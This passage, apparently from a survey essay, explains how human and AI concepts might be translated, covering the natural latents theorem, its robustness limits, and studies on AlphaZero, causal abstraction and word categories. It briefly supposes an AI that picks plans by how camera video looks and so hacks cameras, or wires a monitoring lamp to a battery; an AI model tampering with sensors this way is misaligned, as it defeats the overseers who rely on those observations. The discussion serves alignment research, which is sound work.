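Some questions avoid this problem because the observations settle them. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that an image model can closely match people's expectations of what pictures look like and still be organised quite differently inside. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves which concepts such a model must still determine.

They consider two agents who assign the same probabilities to some observations and who agree on how to divide the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the observations with latent variables, which are variables inside the model that nobody observes directly. We can think of a latent variable, or latent, as a concept. Two conditions matter:

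- A latent $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation if the two parts are independent once we know its value, so that it accounts for everything they have in common: $P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda)$.
- A latent satisfies redundancy if each part alone determines it, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

A natural latent is a variable that can be estimated from separate parts of a system and that, once known, makes those parts independent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for a gas at equilibrium in a container. Anyone can estimate it precisely from one region of the gas, and once we know it, observing the molecules in that region gives almost no further information about those in a distant region.

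In a smaller example that can be worked out exactly, two sensors each report a pair of bits. Each pair contains a shared bit $b$ and a private noise bit, $n_1$ for the first sensor and $n_2$ for the second. The three bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Concept | Mediation: explains everything the sensors share | Redundancy: each sensor alone determines it |
|---|---|---|
| $b$ | yes | yes |
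| $b$ together with $n_1$ | yes | no |
| $n_1$ | no | no |
| a constant | no | yes |

Suppose the AI's latent consists of $b$ and $n_2$. A human whose concept is $b$ can translate the latent perfectly by ignoring $n_2$, but a human whose concept is $b$ together with $n_1$ cannot, because the latent contains no information about $n_1$. The second human is left with one bit of uncertainty, even though both models predict the sensors perfectly.

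The theorem assumes that the agents agree on the probabilities of the observations and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, the human's latent is a function of every latent the AI might use if and only if the human's latent is natural.

To prove the "if" part, suppose the human's latent is natural, so it equals both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. These two functions always agree. Since the AI assigns the same probabilities to the observations, they always agree in its model too. Now fix a value $\lambda$ of the AI's latent. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\lambda$, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are also independent. For any value $v$,

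$$P(f_1 = v \mid \lambda) = P(f_1 = v,\ f_2 = v \mid \lambda) = P(f_1 = v \mid \lambda)\,P(f_2 = v \mid \lambda) = P(f_1 = v \mid \lambda)^2$$

The first and last steps hold because the functions always agree, and the middle step uses independence. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so, given $\lambda$, the human's latent has one particular value with certainty.

For the "only if" part, suppose the human's latent is a function of every latent that the AI could use. One such latent is $X_1$, which satisfies mediation because it is constant once we know $X_1$, and so independent of $X_2$. The human's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same reasoning, of $X_2$. So it satisfies redundancy, and since the theorem already assumes mediation, it is natural.

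That assumption is necessary. A reader noted in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* that a constant is a function of everything, so it can always be translated but carries no information.

When a human wants to understand an AI, the proof requires the human's concept to satisfy redundancy and the AI's latent to satisfy mediation. The shared observations also remove the ambiguity between "high" and "low" that let a swapped map pass the exactness test. If the AI stores 1 where the human stores 0, each model still specifies what the sensors show in that state, which reveals the swap.

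The theorem proves that a translating function exists, but the function could be long and hard to find. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Real concepts rarely satisfy the two conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, with errors measured in bits of uncertainty (entropy). If each part of the observations leaves at most $\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about one latent, and another latent fails mediation by $\epsilon_{med}$ bits, then the second latent leaves at most $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about the first.

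In the worked example, Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which in effect records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The median satisfies redundancy only approximately, because for a nearly fair coin the second batch may not show which side came up more often in the first.

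Wentworth and Lorell summed the uncertainty over all possible pairs of head counts and found that, on average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. A rough calculation gives about 0.06 bits. A thousand flips determine the coin's bias to within about 0.03, so the majority outcome is substantially uncertain only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That range covers about 6 percent of possible biases, each with about one bit of uncertainty.

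The theorem then guarantees that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. This bound can be halved to about 0.06 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly and only one of the two redundancy errors counts. So if an AI models the coin by its exact bias and a human thinks only "mostly heads" or "mostly tails", the AI's state nearly always determines the human's. The human's state does not determine the AI's, because "mostly heads" is compatible with any bias above one half. The median is not a natural latent, since it leaves much of the similarity between the batches unexplained.

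### How much the assumptions carry

#### Agreement on predictions

The proof requires the two agents to assign the same probabilities to the observations, but a capable AI will often predict better than a human. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that near agreement is not enough. Suppose a human is almost certain that a channel copies its million random input bits to the output, and an AI is almost certain that the channel outputs a million fresh random bits. Each assigns the other's hypothesis a probability of $2^{-50}$.

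The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the human's and the AI's predictions is only about 50 bits. The million-bit input is a natural latent for the human to within about a billionth of a bit, and a constant is a natural latent for the AI to the same accuracy. Two sets of predictions that differ by 50 bits can therefore have natural latents that differ by a million bits.

The example does not show that humans and AIs with similar experience would diverge in this way. Its two agents hold opposite views of the channel, and using it once would show which is right. Several readers argued that the agents' concepts should differ in such a case. The more worrying implication is that a modest amount of new evidence can change which concepts are natural, so a translation that works today could fail after an update.

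The post partly fixes this by constructing the latent from randomly resampled observations with a fixed procedure. In the example, the two agents then agree to within about 100 bits, on average, about what each value of the latent implies for the observations. A general bound exists but weakens as the number of observed variables grows. According to the discussion of the 2025 paper, a version of the theory built on Solomonoff induction, which weighs hypotheses by the length of the shortest program that produces them, is robust to approximate agreement.

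#### An agreed division

The two agents must also divide the observations in the same way. In the sensor example, we grouped the readings by sensor. Suppose the AI instead puts both copies of $b$ in one part and the two noise bits in the other. These parts are independent, so even a constant latent satisfies mediation. An AI with a constant latent would meet the condition under its own division, although its state contains no information about $b$.

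Wentworth and Lorell typically picture parts that are separate in space or time, a division that many agents might share. How we divide the data also affects the proven error bound, which grows with the number of observations. The bound is poor if we treat 1,000 rolls of a biased die as 1,000 observations, but much better if we treat them as two batches of 500.

#### Mediation in the AI's model

An AI can predict perfectly without any latent that satisfies mediation. The two sensors have eight equally likely joint readings, and the AI could predict from a list of them. It would then contain no variable for $b$ or any other variable that makes the sensors conditionally independent.

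Whether trained systems are like this is an empirical question. Christiano and colleagues expect real predictors to mix simple heuristics with different models for different situations. Wentworth and Lorell support mediation by observing that a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what two parts of the world have in common. A system with limited capacity that has to predict one part from the other has a reason to represent it. They also cite signs of convergence, such as the success of merging separately trained networks. This evidence is suggestive but does not test the condition.

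#### Noise

An exact natural latent also needs some quantity that can be read without error from both parts. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows that slight noise can remove this quantity. If a random bit replaces the second sensor's copy of $b$ one time in a hundred, every combination of the two copies becomes possible, so no function of the first sensor always equals a function of the second unless both are constant. The sensors still share 0.955 bits of information, but no exact natural latent carries it.

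The approximate theorem works well in this case. If the human's concept is the first sensor's copy of $b$, the second sensor leaves only about 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it, and any latent that satisfies mediation leaves at most 0.09 bits.

Continuous quantities are harder. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) studies pairs of normally distributed measurements. It considers variables that fully explain the agreement between the two measurements, and calculates the least that the second measurement can add about such a variable once the first is known. For two thermometers with a correlation of 0.99, this minimum is about half a bit, compared with the 2.8 bits the thermometers share. It rises towards half a bit as the correlation approaches 1, but is zero when the readings are identical. If the variable can leave some agreement unexplained, the unexplained agreement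 and the information added by the second measurement can both be about a fifth of a bit, but they can't both be lower when the correlation is close to 1.

The same half bit appears with a biased die. However long the first run of rolls is, a second run of equal length halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information, so the exact bias never becomes perfectly redundant. A coarser concept, such as whether a coin favours heads, comes closer to being redundant with longer runs because only biases near one half remain in doubt.

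These results on continuous quantities use a looser definition of a latent than the theorem does, allowing it to be partly random even when all observations are known. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too, but withdrew it because of an error. The general question was still open in July 2026.

### When observations are enough

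Let $k$ be a human concept, which assigns a value to every state in $S_H$. If, for every video, all the human states that could produce it have the same value of $k$, then $k$ is a function of the video, and the indirect map $c^*$ gives the right answer for every state of an AI that predicts the video correctly. "Is there a cat on the screen?" meets this condition, but "Is there a cat in the room?" doesn't, because a real cat and a perfect fake produce the same video.

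For concepts that pass, the videos can serve as the low-level description. If the human's concept and the AI's are both functions of the video, both maps lead out of $\Omega$, so the diagram is a span rather than a pair of maps into a common target. Natural latents over the video qualify, since each part of the observations alone determines them. For the same reason, no exact natural latent over the video can distinguish a real cat from a perfect fake. In the discussion of the paper, a reader argued that people often care about things that typical sensor readings do not determine.

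Approximation doesn't remove this limit, because an average can hide rare cases, as with the loaded die that someone sets to 2. With the probabilities used earlier, hacked cameras are so rare that the video leaves only about 0.008 bits of uncertainty, on average, about whether a real cat is in the room. The concept is almost perfectly recoverable by that measure, but an AI that chooses plans by how the resulting video looks has a reason to bring about the rare cases where the camera is hacked.

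One possible solution is to let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be something other than sensor readings, since the theorem requires only that both agents assign the same probabilities to them. In the gas example, they are the positions and velocities of molecules in two regions, which nobody measures in full. Similarly, a detailed enough description of either of two parts of a real cat would show that a cat is present, and hacking a camera would not put those parts in the room. But the human and the AI would then have to agree on probabilities for the detailed states of two parts of the room, which again requires a shared low-level description, though only of those parts.

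The lamps on the device can stand in for the die as long as nobody tampers with them. Lamp 1 then shows whether the number is high, and lamp 2 shows whether it is even. Their four combinations match the four pairs of human and AI states exactly, so someone who watches both lamps can translate between those states without seeing the die. Once the AI can connect lamp 2 to a battery, a lit lamp 2 no longer guarantees that the number is even, and a person has to look at the die itself.

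## Where is a usable low-level description available in practice?

A person can settle any question about the die by looking at it. Few systems are so easy to inspect. To translate between two models through a low-level description, people need five things:

- Low-level states that they can sample, in order to estimate how often each human state occurs together with each AI state.
- A map from those states to the AI's model that they can compute.
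- A map to the human's model that they can compute.
- Enough detail to support both maps.
- Interventions that they can carry out, because translation probabilities from undisturbed cases can fail once someone acts.

The die meets all five requirements. The table shows how five other candidates compare.

| Candidate | Sampling states | Map to the AI's model | Map to the human's model | Detail | Interventions |
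|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical microstates | impossible at everyday scale | unknown | unknown | complete | only coarse ones |
| Simulator | easy | run the AI on simulated observations | hand-written rules for a few quantities | whatever the programmers included | any variable |
| Game positions | easy | run the AI on the position | players' judgements, or rules in a program | complete | any move or position |
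| Shared images or words | easy | run the AI on each item | labels and ratings | only what the item shows | change the item, but not the thing it stands for |
| The AI's own model | easy, if researchers can run it | already given, if they can read its states | unknown beyond labelled cases | enough only if it refines the human's model | only inside the model |

Physical microstates are the least useful low-level description in practice, although they are the obvious choice in theory. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, and nobody can record their positions, let alone compute from them whether a person in the room is comfortable.

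### Simulators

A simulator gives people full control, since they can set any variable, run the program and start again. But complete access to the low level does not by itself produce the abstraction maps. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor in which they could observe everything. They failed to recover meaningful high-level properties of the chip, although engineers had designed it in layers.

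However, a simulator makes it possible to test a proposed map. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten simulated systems for this purpose in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. One pairs a simulation of gas particles with a gas law. Another pairs a simulation of individual predators and prey with equations for the two populations. A third pairs a simulation of the transistors in the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, with its logic gates or its instructions. For each system, the researchers wrote the correct abstraction map by hand, along with deliberately wrong versions. They then tested which of more than thirty metrics could distinguish the correct maps from the wrong ones.

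Most metrics could not reliably separate valid abstractions from invalid ones. Metrics that compare outputs, input-output responses or the information in internal states were unreliable because two different mechanisms can produce the same data as long as nobody intervenes. Only some of the metrics that compare the effects of interventions separated the two consistently.

The metric that worked best, the causal abstraction error, samples interventions, applies each one to both models, and averages the disagreement between the results. It also changes the low-level variables that the map leaves out, because leaving a variable out of an explanation implies that the variable has no influence. For the human's model of the die, this would mean switching lamp 2 on and off and checking that the number and lamp 1 don't change.

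Méloux and colleagues designed six pairs of valid and invalid abstractions that are indistinguishable on ordinary data or differ only under particular interventions. The causal abstraction error distinguished the valid abstraction from the invalid one in all six pairs, but in only four without its check on left-out variables. Interchange intervention accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues used in their experiments on alignment maps, distinguished them in only two.

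For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a wrong abstraction, but rare errors took more. In one test, the low-level model was a small neural network that ranks the numbers in a list, and the wrong explanation gave the first number the highest rank whenever it was the smallest. In a list of $\ell$ different numbers, this happens once in $\ell$ cases, and the number of interventions needed to catch the error grew in proportion to $\ell$. In general, exposing an explanation that fails in a fraction $p$ of cases takes on the order of $1/p$ interventions. A simulator can run these quickly, but the process is slow when a person has to judge each case. Catching a translation of "safe" that fails once in a thousand cases would take thousands of judgements.

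All these maps came from people who already understood both levels. We can use the causal abstraction error to evaluate a map, but not to find one, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass, as we would expect from Sutter's theorem. Little in the benchmark resembles a human and an AI with cross-cutting models. The microprocessor has two coarse models, but its instructions run on its gates, so one model is presumably a coarser version of the other.

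A simulator also represents only what its programmers included. If they left out the magnet that keeps the die from landing on 5, the translation would pass every test in the simulator and still be wrong about the real device.

### Wind and sea temperature

Nobody has a perfect climate simulator, but long records of measurements can be used instead. In 2016, Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and colleagues used such records to build the model of wind and sea temperature that is the running example in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*.

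Their method groups wind patterns by their effects, putting two together if each temperature pattern has the same probability after either one. It groups two temperature patterns together if they are as likely as each other under every wind pattern. One of the resulting temperature groups matched El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, and another matched its cold counterpart, La Niña, although the researchers had given the method no record of when either had occurred. El Niño did not appear when they grouped the temperature patterns by similarity alone, or when they grouped wind and temperature patterns jointly.

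The die shows why this method is relevant to cross-cutting models. Grouping the six faces by their effect on lamp 1 gives {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, the human's "low" and "high". Grouping them by their effect on lamp 2 gives {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}, the AI's "odd" and "even". Grouping them by their effect on both lamps gives {1, 3}, {2}, {4, 6} and {5}, the coarsest description that supports both maps. One record of low-level measurements can therefore yield either agent's categories, depending on which effects that agent cares about.

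The Pacific was an easy case for two reasons. Climatologists define El Niño numerically, by how far the sea surface in one region rises above its usual temperature, so the researchers could check the result without relying on anyone's judgement. They also knew in advance which effect to group by, whereas we wouldn't know this for an AI whose purposes are unclear.

Only the last requirement is not met. Nobody can experimentally change the winds over the Pacific, and wind and sea temperature affect each other, so wind patterns grouped together because they predict the same temperatures may not cause the same temperatures.

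### Chess positions

Chess comes closest to meeting all five requirements. A position and the moves that led to it form a complete low-level state that both a person and a neural network can take in. Anyone can set up a position and try a move.

The best-known studies use AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in its neural network. They used computer code to map board positions to the human's model. They took some concepts from the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a linear probe to predict its value from the network's activations, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

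The probes recovered many human concepts at least in part. For many concepts, they did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network, but their results improved rapidly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. These comparisons matter because flexible maps can find almost anything in a random network. But the probes show only that the information is present and easy to read, not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves.

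The match did not always improve as AlphaZero became stronger. Stockfish's score for threats first became easier to read from the network and then harder, as did its score for material (the value of the pieces on the board) in the later layers. McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In all 12 positions where the probe's score was too favourable to White, White could capture the black queen. AlphaZero's evaluation may already include this capture, while Stockfish's function scores the board as it stands.

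A later study started from the AI's concepts instead. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They treat a concept as a direction in the space of the network's activations and find it as follows:

1. AlphaZero looks ahead at possible continuations of a game. The researchers take the continuation that it prefers and several worse ones. They then find a direction, using as few neurons as possible, along which the preferred continuation scores at least as high as the worse ones at every step. For plans that avoid something, they reverse the comparison.
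2. They keep the direction only if it contains information that is missing from human games.
3. They keep it only if a second AI, which lacks the concept, improves after training on positions that illustrate it.
4. They turn such positions into puzzles for the grandmasters.

A comparison of 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmaster games gives suggestive evidence that AlphaZero has concepts that people lack. In two of the later layers of AlphaZero's network, the positions from its own games produced activations that varied in more independent directions, although the positions themselves varied in fewer. But grandmasters may know ideas that they rarely get to use in their games.

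In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, preprint), each grandmaster first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
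| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each was tested on few puzzles. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the fourth player's gain one puzzle. The final puzzles may also have been easier, and no comparison group tried them without having seen AlphaZero's solutions.

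The players' comments are more informative. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move that made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a natural developing move but recognised what the provocation achieved after seeing the solution. This player found AlphaZero's move in none of the four puzzles on that concept before the teaching and in two of four afterwards. For another concept, giving up material for space, a grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before the teaching but missed the right move in a new puzzle afterwards.

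Schut and colleagues describe one of the concepts as roughly manoeuvres that span the whole board, but they warn that such labels oversimplify. The puzzles conveyed what the labels left out. Each puzzle is a low-level state that both sides can read, with AlphaZero's answer attached, and the grandmaster had to work out which other positions call for the same idea. Translation into existing human concepts would not have been enough, because the grandmasters had to learn new ones, as the human would if the AI had a state that corresponds to nothing in the human's model.

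### Words and categories

Lists of words or pictures cover more of ordinary life than chess does, and a person and a language model can both sort the same list into groups. The induced correspondence is then a table of how many items fall into each combination of AI group and human group.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model groupings of 1,049 items from 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. The items came from three psychological studies of the 1970s, which also measured how typical of its category people found each item. For each of more than 40 models, the researchers grouped the vectors that represent the words into as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured the overlap between clusters and categories with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

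Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors at a model's input and about 0.55 at its best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

The two groupings have the same number of groups, so one could refine the other only if they were identical. Any score below 1 means that, for these items, some clusters mix human categories and some categories are split between clusters. The score of 0.55 is also favourable, because the researchers used the layer of each model that agreed best with the human categories.

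The models matched people less well within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues tested whether a model's vector for "robin" is likewise closer than its vector for "penguin" to its vector for "bird". At the input layer, the correlation with people's typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models built to generate text. The layers that best reproduced the categories did worse on typicality than the input layer. A translation could therefore be right about which things are birds but lose the difference between typical and marginal ones.

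Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress information more efficiently than people. This conclusion depends on their measure, which adds the information that a group gives about an item to the spread of the model's vectors within each group. The clustering algorithm chooses groups to make this spread small, so categories that people formed for their own purposes will almost inevitably score worse, however well they serve people.

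Word lists have other limits as a low-level description. Shani and colleagues chose the clustering algorithm, and the clusters may not be categories that the model relies on. The method needs access to a model's internal vectors, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Each item also counts equally, although people meet chairs far more often than most other furniture. Translation probabilities from such a list would therefore reflect the psychologists' choice of items rather than how often people encounter them. Finally, a word contains too little detail to show, for example, whether a particular chair is safe to sit on.

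### Recovering the AI's model from its behaviour

In these studies, researchers computed the AI's side from its activations or its search. Researchers who can observe only an AI's behavior may still be able to recover part of its world model. In 2025, Richens, Everitt and colleagues proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that people can extract this model from its choices.

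For example, we can offer the AI two bets on the next ten throws of the loaded die, which shows an even number 70 percent of the time. One bet pays if at most $k$ throws are even, and the other pays if more than $k$ are. An AI that knows this probability will prefer "more than 6", which wins about 65 percent of the time, to "at most 6". It will also prefer "at most 7", which wins about 62 percent of the time, to "more than 7". We can infer from this switch that it expects about seven even numbers in ten throws. Bets on more throws give a more precise estimate.

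The recovered model must be more accurate when the agent is more competent or can pursue longer goals. For an agent that pursues only immediate goals, the theorem gives no useful estimate, because many different models would lead to the same choices.

To offer these bets, we had to know that the AI distinguishes odd from even. The theorem similarly assumes a list of the environment's states that the agent fully observes and that people can use to state goals. The theorem can be used to recover what an agent knows about a low-level description that people already have, but it can't supply that description.

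The result helps show whether a model is missing a distinction. An AI that distinguishes only "odd" and "even" die rolls will do badly at goals about high numbers. If an AI achieves a wide range of goals that people state in terms of the die's faces, under the theorem's assumptions it must have a model of the faces, and that model refines the human's. Models that cut across each other are therefore most likely in areas where nobody has tested the AI on goals stated in human terms, or where it has failed such tests.

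### What stands in for the human's map

Nobody can write down the function that maps a low-level state to "the patient is comfortable". The studies above used substitutes that work within limits: a numerical rule for El Niño, program code for chess concepts, ratings for categories, and the moves grandmasters chose.

Writing a concept as code makes it exact by simplifying it. When AlphaZero's network diverged from Stockfish's score for threats, it may have stopped representing what players mean by a threat, or Stockfish's formula may have been a crude version of that concept that a stronger player would stop using. The probes cannot distinguish these explanations because they compare the network only with the formula.

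Ratings show that many concepts have no sharp boundary. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, whose 1978 study supplied some of the 1,049 items, found that people treat category membership as a matter of degree. A dress is a typical item of clothing, while a sticking plaster is a doubtful one. As with the die that rests between 2 and 4, someone has to decide how to classify the plaster, because ordinary usage doesn't settle it.

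Choices are a noisy sign of what people understand. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else, so the test recorded a failure even though they had seen the idea. Choices also stop being useful where people lack the skill to judge. Before the teaching, the first grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves, and most people could not tell which moves were worth considering. Where an AI outperforms everyone, nobody can label the cases whose labels would be most useful.

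Another weakness of judging explanations is that people often prefer a plausible one to an accurate one, which is partly why Méloux and colleagues built their benchmark around known answers.

Finally, people can judge only what they can perceive. Nobody can tell from a list of molecular positions whether it describes a cat, so someone has to turn the list into a picture or a sentence first. The label then depends on what the picture or sentence shows, so a perfect fake gets the same label as a real cat. Extra detail in the low-level description helps with the human's map only if someone can show it to a person. Nothing on a chessboard is hidden, which is one reason the chess studies worked as well as they did.

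### People pass on concepts without a low-level model

In 2020, Wentworth pointed out a tension in the idea of translating through the low level. Suppose one neural network learns from ordinary photographs and another from infrared images. He argued that mapping between their concepts would require a fairly detailed outside model of the world that both kinds of image come from. Yet people teach each other concepts all the time without such a model, as when a child learns the word "kettle" from a parent without needing the parent's knowledge of physics. Wentworth concluded that concepts should ultimately be grounded in the low level, but that translating between two agents should not require a detailed description of it.

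He noted that the problem is much easier if both agents have the same inputs and outputs, because we can then look for variables that play the same role in predicting the same data. In the general case, one agent may infer what another observes directly. For instance, a person infers from steam that a kettle is hot, while an infrared camera measures its heat.

People are often in the same place at the same time, which gives them pairs of states that two separate sets of images lack. When a parent points at a kettle, the parent's concept occurs together with whatever the child perceives. Translating states requires only such pairs and their frequencies, so nobody has to describe the kettle. We could collect pairs for the two networks by photographing many scenes with both cameras at once.

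This doesn't explain why so few pairs are enough. Children often learn a word from a handful of examples, sometimes from one. Wentworth and Lorell discuss this puzzle in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. Suppose a child sees images of one million bits, and a word could stand for any way of sorting the possible images into two groups. There are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort them, and each labelled example gives at most one bit of information about which is right, so the child would need $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ examples, far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

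Children must therefore choose among very few candidates. Wentworth and Lorell suggest these are clusters a child has already found in its experience. If the clusters don't overlap much, one example of each is enough to attach the right words. Similarly, two labels were enough to identify the human's concept "high" because the human's equation had already ruled out most groupings.

To communicate with words, the speaker and the listener must also have found matching clusters. By the natural latents theorem, their clusters nearly match if they make the same predictions about new data and each person's clusters are approximately natural latents.

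Wentworth and Lorell tested this on a standard dataset of about 150 iris flowers, each with four measurements. They ran the same clustering method twice from different starting points, as if two people had each sorted the flowers. Each run's labels contained about 1.57 bits of information. According to the theorem, the uncertainty about one run's label given the other's should be at most 0.37 bits in one direction and 0.44 in the other. These bounds ignore the small differences between the two runs' predictions. The measured uncertainty was 0.22 bits in both directions, so each labelling provided about 86 percent of the information in the other.

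However, this tests the easy version of Wentworth's problem, because both runs used the same data and the same four measurements. The theorem also requires the two agents to agree on how to divide the world into parts, which Wentworth bases on a shared sense of what is near what in space and time. This is much less than a full low-level description, but it still assumes that the agents share something. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that clusters alone are too simple to capture what most words mean.

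### Do different minds converge on the same concepts?

This explanation relies on different agents finding similar clusters, and several researchers have proposed that they do. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, a claim they call the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As models become more capable, they increasingly agree about which things are similar, even if one learned from images and another from text. Wentworth's related natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds will arrive at roughly the concepts that people use. If either hypothesis is right, two models will already share much of what is needed to translate between them.

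Huh and colleagues found that agreement between vision models and language models reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They left open whether the gap is mostly noise or a real difference.

Critics doubt that the convergence reflects reality. People chose what to photograph, designed the instruments and wrote the texts, so networks trained on such data might agree because they share a human point of view. Adding more datasets broadens that point of view but doesn't remove it. Critics also suspect a selection effect, in which researchers notice features that look alike in two networks, such as edge detectors, and pay less attention to neurons that respond to odd mixtures, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost any efficient image-processing system would need to detect edges, so finding edge detectors everywhere is weak evidence that networks also share concepts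 such as "chair" or "danger".

Another objection is that the best descriptions at different scales may not combine into one. For example, Newton's mass and Einstein's mass agree numerically in everyday conditions but play different roles in the two theories. If so, a system that learned from every scale might end up with a patchwork of concepts instead of a single set that everyone shares.

AlphaZero learned from no human games, so the human concepts in its network can't have come from imitating people. This counts against the view that shared data explains all the overlap between human and AI concepts. But AlphaZero and human players share the complete rules and the same 64 squares, far more than two agents usually share. Even so, some of the match with human concepts faded as the program became stronger, and Schut and colleagues found concepts in its network that grandmasters had to learn.

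The objections may matter less for asking an AI about everyday objects such as kettles and chairs, since critics can accept that systems trained on human data converge on these. They matter more for an AI that works with unfamiliar instruments or at scales where people have few concepts of their own. Even with convergence, people would still need some labelled cases to learn which of an AI's states match which of ours. Wentworth suggested testing convergence directly by passing a concept from one model to the next, as in a game of telephone, and seeing how much of it survives.
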